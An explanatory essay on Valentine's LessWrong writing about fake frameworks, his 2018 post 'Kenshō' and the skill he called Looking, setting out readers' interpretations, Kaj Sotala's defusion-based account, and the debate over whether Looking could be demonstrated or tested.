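# Valentine's "Kenshō" and the idea of Looking, and how they bore on the reception of "Here's the exit"

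## Who is Valentine, and what did he mean by a "fake framework"?

Valentine is the name Michael Smith, a former teacher of reasoning techniques, uses on LessWrong, an internet forum about clear thinking and the risks of artificial intelligence. In November 2022 he published a post there called "Here's the exit", in which he told readers frightened by AI to attend to what they felt in their bodies before going back to the arguments. He had asked the forum for something similar in 2017 and 2018, when he wrote that people can learn some things only by loosening their hold on their usual concepts. Some of those who answered him in 2022 already knew that earlier writing and had opinions about it.

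LessWrong grew up around a long series of essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which its members call the Sequences. The rationalists, as people in the surrounding community call themselves, try to rid their thinking of cognitive biases and apply scientific and probabilistic reasoning to every subject. In 2012 four people founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to turn these aims into everyday habits. Magzter's *58 minutes with Julia Galef*, a profile of one founder, names the other three as the mathematician Anna Salamon, the research scientist Andrew Critch and the "math and science educator Michael Smith". CFAR taught mainly through multi-day workshops. It had 909 alumni by July 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Salamon had taken up the work in 2011 because Yudkowsky found that people struggled to think clearly about AI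 risk, and in December 2016 she announced a new focus on AI safety.

CFAR lists Valentine Smith among its former staff as "Senior Instructor & Cofounder". In his LessWrong profile, he writes that he has been in the rationalist scene since 2011 but "mostly left in late 2018", and that "post-rationalist" probably applies to him, so far as the term means anything. So the posts of 2017 and early 2018 came from an insider who helped teach this community how to reason. He seems to have written the Zen posts in a personal capacity, as Timelines Wiki notes, and CFAR never officially took up the subject.

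### Maps, Gears and ontologies

Rationalists like to say that the map is not the territory. The map is a belief, the territory is the world, and a good belief matches the world. Valentine accepted this metaphor, but his two main posts of 2017 are about features of maps other than their accuracy.

He published *Gears in understanding* on 12 May 2017. Its central example is an opaque box with one gear showing at each end. You can't tell which way the right gear will turn when you turn the left one, so all you can do is ask Joe, who has looked inside and says clockwise. The more people look and agree with him, the more sensible it is to believe them. If you open the box, you can see how each gear drives the next and work out which way the last one turns. If your answer differs from Joe's, either he is wrong or you have misread the gears, and it no longer matters much how many people agree with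 him.

Valentine calls a model "made of Gears" to the degree that its parts constrain one another like this. He offers some tests. If the model turned out false, how much else could you infer? Can you coherently imagine one part being different while the model stays accurate? If you forgot one part, could you work it out from the rest? A child who carries the 1 in addition because the teacher said so will get the right sums but do badly on these tests, since the child can easily imagine the sums coming out right without carrying. LessWrong's wiki entry *gears level* adds a later gloss by the writer John Wentworth, who says that such models make falsifiable predictions about the inside of a system, separate from its outward behaviour.

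Gears don't guarantee truth, and *Gears in understanding* discusses models that are worth having even though they lack gears. Valentine observes that some religious beliefs are too abstract to predict anything, yet a few former atheists told him that becoming Christian had made them nicer people. He thought it might be worth exploring how to "tap the power of faith without taking epistemic damage".

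Two months later, Valentine (2017) gave a general answer in *In praise of fake frameworks*, which recommended deliberately using outlooks that the user considers "probably or obviously wrong" in some important way. The post appeared on 11 July 2017, six months before "Kenshō", though readers often group it with his 2018 posts.

The argument rests on his notion of an ontology, which is the set of things a person treats as basic when building a map, together with the rules for combining them. On a roadmap, roads are basic. Knowing that roads consist of atoms won't get you across a strange city, and the same kind of map would work in a video game whose roads contain no atoms. Classical mechanics, on his account, starts from mass, position and time, with Newton's laws as the rules. The Big Five model of personality starts from five traits that researchers found in data, while Myers-Briggs, the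 older and more popular scheme, starts from four distinctions that came from thinking about Carl Jung's theories.

Whatever is basic in the ontology you are using feels real, and Valentine thinks people get into trouble when they switch ontologies without noticing. For example, they go from an everyday ontology that includes roads to that of physics, find no roads there, and start to wonder whether roads exist. He suspects it is a "type error" to call an ontology correct or incorrect, though one can ask how well it fits, as one would of a toolkit.

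### Using a framework you think is wrong

His first example is the feeling most people have that humanity divides into extroverts and introverts. The feeling is partly right, because many of the traits people associate with extroverts do go together. But people apparently don't fall into two clusters; extraversion looks more like height, with most people somewhere in the middle. People don't separate "these traits go together" from "there are two kinds of people", so evidence for the first feels like evidence for the second.

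Valentine suggests assuming that the intuition is false and then using it anyway, inside a "mental sandbox" (programmers use the word for a sealed-off area in which they can run code they don't trust). He thinks that keeping only what research has established is safe but too slow, since nobody has researched everything, and the Big Five itself exists because researchers started from folk ideas about personality. Trusting the intuition doesn't work either, because it is wrong somewhere and you can't tell in advance where. In the sandbox, you let yourself half believe in the two types and see what else you would expect of them. You might guess, for example, that more extraverted people wear more decorative clothing. Anyone could check that guess, even though it came from a framework you had labelled as made up.

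The example he cares about more is ki. About fifteen years before the post, he was learning aikido, a Japanese martial art, from teachers who told him to "extend ki", a kind of energy that flows through the body and beyond it. This made no sense to what he calls his "physics brain", but he went along with it and found he could do things he couldn't do before. It took him more than a decade to learn enough about body mechanics, and about how brains model movement, to explain in physical terms why moving with the flow of ki had worked. He says he needed to reconcile the two ontologies eventually, and that it would have been bad to believe in both ki and physics without feeling confused. But he had learned aikido in the meantime, and he thinks it "twists the definition" of rational to say he should have refused the lesson.

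This puts the aikido student in much the same position as the child who carries the 1. Both get results by doing what the teacher says, and neither could explain why it works. In July, Valentine adds that it can be reasonable to rely on a method this way for a while, provided you know that you don't understand why it works.

A lot depends on whether the idea of ki itself helped Valentine learn. Years later, a reader called gaspardbos asked him in the comments whether it had, or whether going along with it had merely kept him on good terms with a master who had real skill to pass on. Valentine replied that the idea was "pretty central", and that he still uses it. He compared it to a choir teacher's advice to land on high notes from above, which improved his singing although notes are not above or below anything. When he teaches these movements himself, he finds that explaining body mechanics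 doesn't get the results that "extending ki" does, though he allows that better methods may exist. This is one teacher's experience, and he describes no comparison of students taught in different ways. Still, the claim is modest and quite believable, since coaches often teach with false pictures.

The benefits he claims go beyond physical skill. The Enneagram, a scheme of nine personality types, gave him ideas about how other minds might differ from his and helped him see his father's sternness as affection. He has mostly stopped using it and doubts that the nine types match any natural grouping, but he kept what he had noticed about his father. He also thinks that people who try only frameworks they can already fit into physics will struggle to notice things that physics doesn't easily describe.

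He insists that this doesn't challenge reductionism, which he takes to mean that any set of ontologies that fit experience can be absorbed into a richer one. Some years later, a commenter called TAG objected that reductionists also expect the whole structure to rest on fundamental physics, and that this expectation can fail, for instance if nobody can establish truth beyond usefulness. TAG seems right about what reductionists believe, but the objection does little to weaken the practical advice, which needs only Valentine's weaker claim. In the case of ki, the explanation did turn up.

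### Can the sandbox hold?

The obvious danger of using a fake framework is that you come to believe it. Valentine says he used to "adopt and cling to" every ontology he tried, which made the world seem very mysterious. He thinks he has stopped, and concludes that avoiding this is a learnable skill. He calls it an open question how to use an obviously wrong ontology without harming your other beliefs, and his best answer is "Try to sandbox." If sandboxing is the wrong skill, he would like to hear what to use instead.

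Valentine explained how to use a fake framework in *Mythic Mode*, a February 2018 post about treating your life as a story in which you are a character. You mark clearly when you enter the framework and when you leave it. While inside, you don't stop to check whether a coincidence means anything, because checking spoils the effect. Afterwards, you keep your "insights" separate from your other beliefs and let your normal way of thinking go over what happened. He warns that this is "playing with epistemic fire" and that readers who aren't sure they can do it may be better off not trying for now.

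Valentine gives an example from his own life. He was looking for a Zen teacher and found none nearby, so he went into mythic mode, decided that the role that fitted him was the warrior-monk, and felt called to New York, where a monk of the Shaolin tradition taught. Chores delayed him for a week, and he arrived on the day the monk got back from a long trip to Argentina. From outside the story, Valentine says, this is quite possibly confirmation bias, and the journey worked as an expensive signal to himself to keep up some programme of exercise and meditation. He had done the movement sequence he learned there almost every morning since.

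Up to this point the sandbox works. But he goes on to say that nobody knows it was confirmation bias either, because the "social web" influences what people notice, and some apparent coincidences are therefore "probably orchestrated". The social web comes from *The Intelligent Social Web*, a post he had published the day before, which describes people as players in improvised theatre that nobody directs and is labelled "Fake Framework" at the top. He had stepped out of one fake framework and was using another to explain what he saw. He then imagines that he might have seen the monk's travel dates on a website without registering them, which is harmless and needs no framework to explain. Still, his use of the second framework suggests that even someone with a lot of practice keeps fake frameworks less separate from the rest of their thinking than the word "sandbox" implies.

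In a comment on the 2017 post, a reader called turchin had proposed the stricter approach of holding several ontologies at once and giving each a probability. You could act on any of them, discount the expected benefit by your doubt, and adjust the probabilities as results came in. ChristianKl answered that this misses the point. An engineer who models an aeroplane with Newton's laws gains nothing by assigning one probability to Newton and another to general relativity, and Valentine could do things with ki that he couldn't do without it, whatever its chances of being true. Turchin replied that a student who gave ki a 50 per cent chance could still do all the exercises. The student would expect half the gain, and would revise the probability according to how well ki worked and how well its rivals explained the same facts.

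ChristianKl has the stronger argument about when to use a framework, since engineers are right to use Newton's laws even though the laws are known to be inexact. But turchin offers a discipline for deciding what to believe afterwards, which the sandbox lacks. Suppose a student starts with even odds between ki and body mechanics, and his throws improve when he imagines ki flowing. If both accounts predict the improvement equally well, the odds stay even. The improvement gives him a reason to keep using the ki framework, but no reason to believe it over body mechanics. Valentine was worried about people mistaking this kind of success for a reason to believe.

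### What "fake" came to mean

Under *The Intelligent Social Web*, a reader wrote that he couldn't see what was fake about the framework. Valentine answered that by "fake" he meant something more like "illusory", and not necessarily "wrong": a framework comes from your mind, not from the territory. When you look at a glass of water, you don't see molecules, and "that's dihydrogen monoxide" is a thought you add. "That person must be unstable" is also an added thought, but mistaking it for an observation is much more likely to do harm. He most wanted the label on frameworks that seem obviously true. Without it, he thought, people either can't benefit from a framework because they are suspicious of some part of it, or come to believe all of it because it gets results, as many did for centuries with astrology.

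The 2017 post already uses both senses. It defines fake frameworks as wrong ones and later recommends thinking of roads, molecules and quarks as fake too. Calling ki fake in the first sense is a reason to be careful with it, but in the second sense chemistry is as fake as ki, so the label doesn't help you decide which to trust. A commenter pointed out, and Valentine agreed, that this was a strange reading of map and territory by the standards of the Sequences, closer to what philosophers call direct realism, the view that we perceive the world itself and not an inner picture of it.

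He had a reason to prefer the second sense. He told the same reader that people who stop noticing the interpretations they add have a much harder time "Looking at what's true". Looking, with a capital L, is the skill he had introduced in "Kenshō" a month earlier, that of attending to experience before interpreting it. In that post he said that switching between frameworks is not Looking, but he still recommended the practice to rationalists as a way to stretch something in them that he usually found rigid and thought kept them from Looking. In his view they were always interpreting, whether through probability theory or decision theory, and however good those tools might be, it helped to be able to put them down for a second.

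## What did "Kenshō" claim, and what is Looking?

Valentine published *Kenshō* in January 2018 and opened it by saying that he had experienced enlightenment the previous September. He meant that he had been in something like the state people call enlightenment, and had returned to it a few times in the four months since, but he didn't claim to be enlightened. Students of Rinzai Zen, a Japanese school of Buddhism, would call his experience a kenshō, a moment of understanding that makes the path clear but falls short of full attainment.

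When his kenshō came, Valentine fell over laughing and hardly stopped for two days, because what he saw seemed so obvious. He says it was less like learning something than like "bothering to notice what you already know". When he tried to tell people what it was, those who had had a kenshō of their own followed him easily, but most others just got confused. He wrote about that confusion, hoping he could at least explain why his earlier explanations had failed.

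### The people who never look up

Valentine asks readers to imagine a world where everyone has forgotten how to look up from their phones. They navigate with maps and cameras and talk by text. One day you look up, see the world, and text your friend Alex to do the same. Alex sends you a photo of the phone. You insist, and Alex types the words "looks up". You tell Alex to look above the text, and Alex says there is only a menu there, with nothing above it, and asks if you're okay. Alex has no concept that "look up" could refer to, and you only know how to reach Alex by text. Perhaps you could meet and lift Alex's head, but you have never used your hands like that, and you might hurt someone.

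Valentine had been having this conversation about the phrase "it's okay". He had told people that everything is fundamentally okay, including pain and death, and that even the end of humanity would be tragic and still okay. Some thought he meant that nothing matters. Others thought he was promising that enlightened people feel good whatever happens. He rejects both readings because he meant "it's okay" as an instruction, like "look up", and not as something to think. He had also told people to set aside their interpretations "and just look". If they answered that this was the map and territory distinction, he thought they were still looking at their phones.

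A commenter called dsatan, who also claimed to be able to Look, explained how such instructions work. "Go wash the dishes" is neither true nor false, and most of dsatan's advice was of that kind. One exercise was to pick up a nearby object and notice the immediate impression that it is there. Another was to start to put a hand on a hot stove and notice the urge to slip the hand around it. These are good instructions because you can tell whether you have followed them. "It's okay" is a poor one because it has the form of a statement, in this case about death. Another reader, who thought they recognised the skill, called it a terrible way to describe the feeling and preferred "Don't freak out", which is clearly an instruction.

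Valentine thinks most people lack the Gears to understand enlightenment intellectually. They don't notice, because they file what they hear under the nearest concept they have and feel that they have understood. He says this is why Zen teachers give students koans, riddles and odd little stories that thinking can't resolve. With luck, trying to resolve one jams the student's thinking, and the student sees "it". Only then does the student have the raw data to build a new kind of Gear. Rationalists like to dissolve koans by showing where the puzzle goes wrong. Valentine compares this to installing an app that blocks any message that might jam your phone.

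The skill that Alex lacks stands for Looking. Valentine concedes that Looking is related to "Seeing With Fresh Eyes", a theme of the Sequences, but warns that anyone who equates the two will miss the point. He says you need Looking to escape a trap in which your ways of gathering information rule out a whole kind of data. He calls this "an ontological version of confirmation bias". In ordinary confirmation bias, you discount evidence against what you believe. Alex's problem is different because nothing that appears on the screen could count as the street.

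Valentine had brought on his kenshō deliberately and promised a post explaining how. When a reader said almost six years later that the post had never appeared, he replied that it was *Mythic Mode* and added, "I guess that went over everyone's heads."

### Three claims in one post

"Kenshō" makes three claims that need different support, though readers tended to accept or reject them together. Valentine says that his experience was of something real, that words can't convey it to people who haven't had it, and that this failure exposes a gap in how rationalists think about knowledge.

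Valentine is sure that there is an "it", and that his brain wasn't merely producing a feeling of profundity. To him, arguments to the contrary sound like attempts to prove that he has no subjective experience. But even if nobody can argue him out of having had the experience, he could still be wrong about what it showed him, as people are when they wake up certain that they have solved a problem in a dream. One commenter, who had grown up evangelical and left, suspected that Valentine had gained no new understanding and had only cut away some of life's complications, which would also make everything seem to fit. The commenter thought real enlightenment feels like realising how much you don't understand.

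The claim about words combines two claims, that words can't give someone the skill of Looking and that they can't describe what the skill is. A commenter called Vanessa suggested sending Alex a diagram of light from the screen entering the eye, and of the muscles that would have to move for other light to get in. Alex might understand the diagram perfectly and still not manage to move those muscles. Somebody objected that Alex would take it to be about pictures of people with phones, since Alex has never seen anything else. Another reader answered that, by this reasoning, nobody could tell you what a banana is like, because all you ever receive is light on your retina. The point was that people build a model of the world from whatever signals they get, and you can tell them things about that model, which seems right. Words often can't give someone a skill, such as riding a bicycle, but they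 can usually describe it.

Valentine used a nonsense word in a comment to isolate the claim about knowledge. Suppose some people understand a thing called flibble and can discuss it with one another, but can't explain it to anyone else, and whatever makes people suddenly get it has little to do with the explanations. Valentine said he did not care what flibble was. He was interested in what seemed to be a general skill of getting it, which he described as getting your ontology to update when you have no idea beforehand what the update will be. The skill is as hard to explain as flibble, so you need some of it before you can acquire it. If such a skill exists, a theory of knowledge that covers only how to weigh evidence within your present categories is incomplete.

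Two readers immediately said that this was much clearer than the post. Another gave similar everyday examples. Alcohol makes you worse at driving and at judging whether you can drive, and people with no dress sense can't tell that their clothes look bad.

A less impressed reader, who had studied classical music for ten years, said he couldn't convey in writing what it is like to play a Bach prelude, and that nothing much about epistemology follows from this. Valentine replied that people who can't play can still listen, and asked him to imagine explaining music in a world where nobody else could hear it. But the dispute was about whether rationalists are deaf in this way. The flibble argument makes it plausible that someone could be. To show that his readers were, Valentine would need an actual flibble, so he can't be as indifferent to what it is as he says.

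An explanation can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In *Jonathan Claybrough's Shortform*, Claybrough wondered whether meditation was to blame for Valentine and dsatan explaining themselves so badly. Valentine answered that, at least for his own post, "The insight was too new", since he had written the post only four months after having the insight.

### What readers took Looking to be

In a later comment under *Kenshō*, someone asked Valentine what you use instead if you bypass your own mental machinery. He answered, "Direct embodied perception prior to thought." He explained that when you look at a table and just see a table, you miss nearly everything you are experiencing. If you put the idea of a table aside, you start to notice small differences in colour, the grain of the wood, and the way the light glances off it. He took another example from the spiritual writer Michael Singer,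 who sees a rainbow on a walk and thinks that it is beautiful. Singer must have known this already to think the words, so the words added nothing, and he could stay with what came before them. Most people carry on thinking. The rainbow reminds them of an ex, then of the break-up, and soon they are having an imaginary argument.

A commenter called Moral Of Story had suggested something similar, comparing Looking to drawing. To draw well, you have to put down the lines you see and not the objects you take them for, which is why some teachers have students copy a photograph upside down. Looking would mean doing this with mental phenomena, a layer or two above raw vision. If so, similar exercises should train both skills, which Moral Of Story offered as a testable prediction.

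Another reader reasoned that something in us must build our ontologies in the first place, and that Looking might mean deliberately engaging it. The reader gave the example of intuitionistic logic, which, unlike classical logic, doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. The reader used to judge arguments for it by classical rules, and after a long time with the subject became able to judge them on their own terms. Valentine seemed to be describing a way to make that kind of change immediately, but the reader couldn't tell what it was.

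The same reader then came across the drawing comparison and decided that it tied most of these guesses together. Looking was "the ability to see your experiences for what they are", and drawing trains only the part that concerns sense data. When you look at an apple, you also experience it *as* an apple, and you can notice that too. I find this the most useful of the short definitions because it connects the table with the discussion of ontologies. Noticing the grain of the wood is just close attention, but if you can notice yourself classifying the thing as a table, you have some chance of classifying it differently.

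A commenter called clone of saturn offered a more deflationary explanation, guessing that "looking up from the screen" might just be what happens to people who meditate a lot. They find that they can change their mental state on purpose, and their present state stops seeming so special or all-encompassing, though it still colours everything they think.

Valentine's own gloss has a weakness that these others mostly avoid. He treats experience prior to thought as "reality prior to thought", but even wordless experience isn't the world itself, because the brain has already done a lot of processing by the time someone sees, say, a rainbow.

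### Kaj Sotala's explanation

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer who had meditated for several years, published *My attempt to explain Looking, insight meditation, and enlightenment in non-mysterious terms* on 8 March 2018. He had liked Valentine's posts, but the comments saying that nobody could explain the subject from a third-person perspective annoyed him. After talking to Valentine, he had realised that he already knew how to Look and had experienced something like the kenshō himself. He agreed that reading an explanation wouldn't produce the experience, but thought it could still tell people what the experience was.

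He starts from cognitive fusion, a term from Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, a form of psychotherapy. You fuse with a thought or emotion when you experience its content as a fact about the world rather than as something your mind has made. If you are furious with someone, it seems a fact that everything is their fault. Fusion is useful when a car is coming at you and you need to react without stopping to reflect that danger is a mental construct. It helps you focus but makes you less flexible. Therapists teach simple ways to undo it, such as changing "I am a terrible person" to "I'm having the thought that I am a terrible person", or repeating "terrible" until it stops meaning anything.

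Sotala sees many kinds of meditation as practice in defusion. You concentrate on your breath, and soon it occurs to you that you have something more important to do. If you argue with that thought, you have lost your focus, even if you win the argument. The practice is to leave the thought's content alone and return to the breath. Over time, you begin to catch distractions before they take hold, and to notice smaller and smaller pieces of what is going on in your mind.

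His first example is an app that played the sound of a struck woodblock fifty times a minute. At first he heard each strike as a single sound, but after a while he noticed that its beginning differed from its end, and that it came with a sense of motion and a faint picture of one thing hitting another. He hadn't fully realised that he was picturing anything. The picture kept changing, from a hammer in a dwarven mine to two wooden sticks to drops of water landing on his phone.

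The other example mattered more to him. He noticed himself thinking that he couldn't be happy, and then noticed that the thought came with an image of a young, cheerful, outgoing girl. He had been comparing himself with her, seeing that he wasn't that kind of person, and concluding that he couldn't be happy. Once he saw how narrow his idea of a happy person was, he could fix it. In both examples, a stimulus led to an image, which led to a conclusion, and he was normally aware only of the conclusion. Looking, as Sotala understands it, is having the mental sharpness to notice "slightly lower-level processing stages" like the image.

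He has only introspection to go on, and concentrating hard on a sound might create pictures that weren't there before. The happiness example is less open to this doubt, since correcting the image got rid of the problem. "Slightly lower-level" is also a sensible claim, because he says only that he reaches a step earlier than usual, not that he reaches reality or the lowest level.

Sotala also suggests why Alex can't look up. Suppose you have a date with someone you like very much, and you are so anxious to make a good impression that you can't relax. You would do better if you could defuse from the thought that the evening is important. But you want to defuse from it because the evening is important, so every attempt strengthens the thought. Alex is in the same position, trying to use the phone to get away from it.

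He thinks that suffering works this way too. Pain turns into suffering when we flinch from it, out of a gut-level belief that we must avoid it no matter what. You can gradually learn to Look at the flinching, much as people with a phobia of dogs get used to dogs. But if you do it to make the pain stop, you are still flinching, so he suggests doing it from another motive, such as curiosity, and at times when you aren't in terrible pain. According to the Buddhist psychology he draws on, you may then discover that the mind consists of many parts, one of which turns what the others report into the story of a single "I". People who watch this happen still use the word "I", but they stop feeling that there is an "I" that bad feelings could harm.

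### Did Sotala capture it?

Valentine replied "Yep" to Sotala's definition, but added that before you Look at a belief, it seems like how things are rather than like a belief or any other kind of mental content. He also rejected the strongest reading of his post, saying he hadn't meant that nobody could explain Looking from a third-person perspective.

Some readers wondered how a definition about watching your own mind could cover Valentine's stories of Looking at other people. In one, he Looked at a pushy acquaintance who wanted advice on being more productive, and got the impression that the man's social strategies were hurting him without his knowing it. A commenter pointed out that you also experience other people through your own mental processes, so paying attention to how you perceive someone can help you notice things about them that you would normally skip. Valentine wrote that he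 felt understood.

Sotala had written mostly about suffering, which Valentine considered an important special case, but Valentine cared more about Looking at ontologies. He worried that if rationalists defined Looking in terms of their favourite ontology, they would use the definition in place of the skill and never apply the skill to that ontology. His example of what they might miss was that there are no objects, and that we create objects in order to think.

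Wei Dai, a member of the forum, answered that Yudkowsky had already made much the same point: people looking at a green cup think that the cup is green, not that the picture of it in their visual cortex is green. He asked whether the trouble was that LessWrong accepted this intellectually but not in practice, and Valentine said it was. Valentine added that members discuss their ontology from inside it, which can show only that it is consistent. That is a fair warning, though it applies to everybody, and it makes the difference between his view and Sotala's much smaller than the phone parable had suggested.

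One commenter welcomed the clarity of Sotala's post but thought that Valentine, despite approving of it, believed it left out important aspects of Looking and perhaps couldn't cover them. Valentine agreed that it left some out ("yes, for sure") and answered "maybe?" to whether it couldn't cover them. He expected to return to Sotala's interpretation at the end of a series he was writing and take it as given, by which time it would "mean something slightly different". He later gave up the series without showing readers the difference, having decided that LessWrong wasn't interested.

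Valentine has also mostly stopped talking about Looking. The word came to seem "prideful" to him, because it implies a capacity that some people have and others lack, and that it's better to have it. He now describes the insight of kenshō as what you recognise when you stop restricting your perceptions with your cognitive frames. He adds that the conceptual mind will mistake this sentence for understanding, like a language model explaining a painting when it has only ever handled text.

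## Could anyone test whether Looking was real?

Even readers who thought they knew what Valentine meant by Looking could doubt that he had learned to do it, or that it had helped him. In the comments on *Kenshō*, readers mixed several complaints: he wouldn't demonstrate the skill, he explained away disagreement, he used the limits of language as an excuse, and they had only his word for any of it. He answered some of these complaints better than others.

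### "Show me the cake"

Ben Pace, a LessWrong member who knew Valentine, wrote that plenty of people claim to have found deep truths they can't explain, and most of them don't have much to show for it. He said he would change his mind if Valentine wrote a series of recognisably useful posts about something other than enlightenment, and then revealed that his kenshō had made them possible.

Valentine answered with a list of what he called "crazy shit". He said he could cut through confusion far more easily and no longer needed force to change his mind. He had noticed that some of his unconscious social and sexual strategies were hurting people, and that when he caught these strategies, they tried to turn into a show of remorse. Seeing this had let him make up with an ex he had treated badly, and they were now very good friends. He could go for 36 hours or more "at high function", which he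 had tested a few times but avoided because it was hard on his body. He was "basically not suffering", so he found it easier to be with people who were. He could also form unusually deep pacts with others who knew how to Look.

The best evidence is a prediction, because it is harder to fool yourself with a prediction than with a memory. Valentine was reworking some of CFAR's teaching material, and he had predicted that the new version would affect one group of participants more deeply, in a particular way. He was following up with people from Prague and said that in many cases it had worked slightly better than he expected. But he gave no figures and didn't say what result would have counted as a failure.

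Said Achmiz, the most persistent critic, wasn't satisfied. Valentine had said that he didn't care about selling anyone on enlightenment and wanted to discuss the gap in epistemology that it exposed. Achmiz compared him to a baker who announces a new technique, mentions the amazing cake he made with it, and then, when people ask for a slice, says he would rather talk about the technique. Achmiz's point was that the cake is the only reason to care about the technique. After this, people in the thread used "cake" to mean a benefit of Looking that someone without the skill could recognise.

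Achmiz welcomed Moral Of Story's comparison of Looking to drawing because drawing produces results that other people can see. A realistic picture impresses people who can't draw and have never heard of any special way of seeing. He made a similar point about whistling. Someone may not be able to explain how to whistle, but people will certainly notice if they do it in front of them.

Some of Valentine's defenders answered that not every skill has an obvious product. The commenter clone of saturn guessed that the results weren't very impressive anyway, because the easy gains from meditation were satisfying but mostly private, and the harder ones amounted to "an odd form of wireheading". Wireheading means producing the feeling of reward directly, without whatever the feeling is supposed to track. That guess would explain the lack of a demonstration, but Valentine could hardly use it, since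 he had claimed much more.

dsatan did try to serve some. One example was the "personal bubble", the space around you in which a stranger feels too close. dsatan said you can deliberately expand it on a bus and watch how other people move. Anyone could try this, but it wouldn't test Looking, because dsatan also said that people without the skill can learn it once somebody points it out. Looking was supposedly what you need to find such things unaided. Achmiz replied that body language is real and useful, and that plenty of people had noticed it without a capital letter.

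Valentine himself replied with an analogy to mathematical proof. Suppose you understand proof and nobody around you does, and they insist you show what it has done for you in terms they already accept. You might manage a clever trick, but they would only think you were a sorcerer, and they still wouldn't understand proof. Oliver Habryka, another member who knew him, thought you could show people the value of proof quite easily, by giving them false proofs to untangle or physics puzzles that careful reasoning would help them solve. Valentine said this would work on students like Habryka, but he had taught mathematics to future schoolteachers, many of whom found it boring and treated proofs as a ritual for getting grades. The only thing that reached them was hearing that their grasp of mathematics would affect the children they taught.

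This is a fair point about teaching, but it supports Achmiz's position more than Valentine's, because Valentine found a benefit that the trainees could recognise even though they didn't understand proof. Habryka asked for the equivalent for Looking, a concrete problem that it would make easier. Valentine liked the question and promised to try to answer it, though he doubted that Habryka would find the answer satisfying, and he doesn't seem to have posted one.

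Valentine eventually lost his temper. He had warned people that they wouldn't recognise cake if he gave it to them, and when he gave it to them, they told him it didn't count. He offered some more: a deeper kind of resolve, an unshakable sense of your own worth, ways to remove self-deception, and an understanding of what had made the scientific revolution possible. Then he asked whether all of that was forbidden too, and concluded that he couldn't give Achmiz cake "Because YOU WON'T LET ME." Achmiz answered that he would allow all of it, and asked for an example of each. He asked, for instance, which self-deception Valentine had removed and what he had discovered by removing it.

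Valentine's charge has some force, because critics who discount every report of an inner change would dismiss even a large change. But several of his claims were about outward effects, and critics could reasonably ask what had happened.

### If you disagree, you haven't seen it

*Kenshō* told readers in advance that most of them would misunderstand it. When they objected, Valentine said the comments were doing a "beautiful job" of illustrating what he meant. One critic compared this to telling an unbeliever that he would see God's glory if sin hadn't blinded him. The critic wanted either a description of Looking or a good result from it, because otherwise "the recondite and the obscurantist look very much alike". Religious language put some readers off, but they worried more that any reaction could be made to fit the claim, and much of the charge of mysticism comes from that worry.

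Readers' confusion isn't evidence that Looking is real if they would be just as likely to be confused if it weren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give Looking a 20 per cent chance of being a real skill, and that if it is real, a reader who lacks it has a 90 per cent chance of being confused by the post. Vague posts confuse people whether or not there is anything behind them, so suppose the chance is also 90 per cent if Looking isn't real. The probability that Looking is real and the reader is confused is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that it isn't real and the reader is confused is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Given the confusion, the chance that Looking is real is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72), which is still 20 per cent, and it would still be 20 per cent after a thousand confused comments.

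By the same arithmetic, the confusion is no evidence against Looking either. A skill can be hard to describe and still have testable effects. Valentine's better evidence was that people who had had a kenshō understood him at once and volunteered details that he recognised. But people easily agree with each other in conversation, and converts to a religion recognise one another too. A stricter test would ask people who say they can Look to read a set of anonymous accounts, some by others who can Look and some by well-read outsiders imitating them, and pick out the real ones. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that they have a 70 per cent chance of succeeding if Looking is real and 10 per cent if it isn't. Success would raise the probability that Looking is real from 20 per cent to about 64, and failure would lower it to about 8. So Looking is falsifiable, although Valentine often defended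 it in a way that made it seem otherwise. Success would show only that these people shared something recognisable, which might still be useless or misleading.

The commenter Conor predicted that Valentine would say he didn't get it, and asked how one could falsify that claim, but Valentine replied that Conor did know the basics. Veedrac still wanted an answer to Conor's question. Several of the listed benefits already seemed to describe Veedrac, who asked how Valentine would distinguish someone born enlightened from someone with a shallow imitation of enlightenment.

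Another commenter, who thought he understood Valentine, answered with the phone parable, saying you can tell because you can see that the other person's head is down. When Achmiz asked for a real example, the commenter described a dance student who didn't understand what it was to care about something. She had told him to do whatever he had to, so he switched on hair clippers and grabbed a handful of her knee-length hair. She screamed and stormed out, but he says she came back a week later and finally understood. Achmiz thought this was clever but not at all mysterious. He seems right, since anyone can frighten a person by threatening something she loves.

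### The demand for a model

Vanessa Kosoy, who drew her diagram for Alex to describe looking up as seen from the outside, didn't expect a description to give her the experience. She wanted a third-person model because it would suggest experiments, help people see what they stood to gain, and show that Valentine was at least talking about something coherent. On this view, people who can't convey an experience in words should still say what happens to those who have it.

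Valentine told her that her idea of a model was "too low-dimensional", and that widening it was what he was pointing at. He asked her to imagine being the first human to get language, surrounded by people who only grunt, and the relief when a second person gets it and they can talk. He said that a friend had been with him during his kenshō, and that the two had coordinated easily ever since, even when the friend was deeply depressed. Kosoy asked whether kenshō had a mathematical description and, if not, how Valentine's brain, which obeys mathematical laws, could understand it. Valentine asked in return what a mathematical description was, and how the facts she was relying on had got into her head.

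His analogy suggests a test. The grunting tribe wouldn't understand the first two speakers, but it would soon notice that one of them could go over a hill, come back and tell the other where the deer were. Another commenter made the same point about the phone world, where two people who had looked up could signal to each other by gestures, and everyone else would have to call it telepathy. If Looking made coordination as easy as Valentine said, pairs who could Look should do better than other close friends at some task that outsiders could score.

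Ruby, a more sympathetic reader who meditated, thought Valentine could write a post that would satisfy Habryka. Valentine said he was "honestly flummoxed" about how to do it and asked for pointers. Ruby replied that a persuasive post would contain either Valentine's observations and reasons to trust them, or a mechanism and its predictions. Ruby argued that even an AI without consciousness could work out what consciousness does for humans and decide whether it wanted some.

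Ruby also came closer than anyone else in the thread to naming measurable effects. He expected enlightened people to stay emotionally stable under intense stress, uncertainty or tragic loss, and to be better at facing uncomfortable truths, and so less prone to motivated reasoning. He didn't claim to be enlightened, but he had noticed small gains in both and was willing to bet on the effects. Achmiz thanked him and asked how they might set up the bet. Ruby thought the experiments would be expensive and declined to design them in a comment thread.

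Two months later, Sotala's account supplied much of the description Kosoy wanted. Later attempts include *Intuitive self-models 6. Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE*, a 2024 LessWrong post that attempts a model of awakening, covering what happens to anxiety, memory and thoughts about oneself. It draws on books, research and conversations with friends who say they have had the experience. The model may be wrong, but it shows that people can at least try to write one.

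### Stories people tell afterwards

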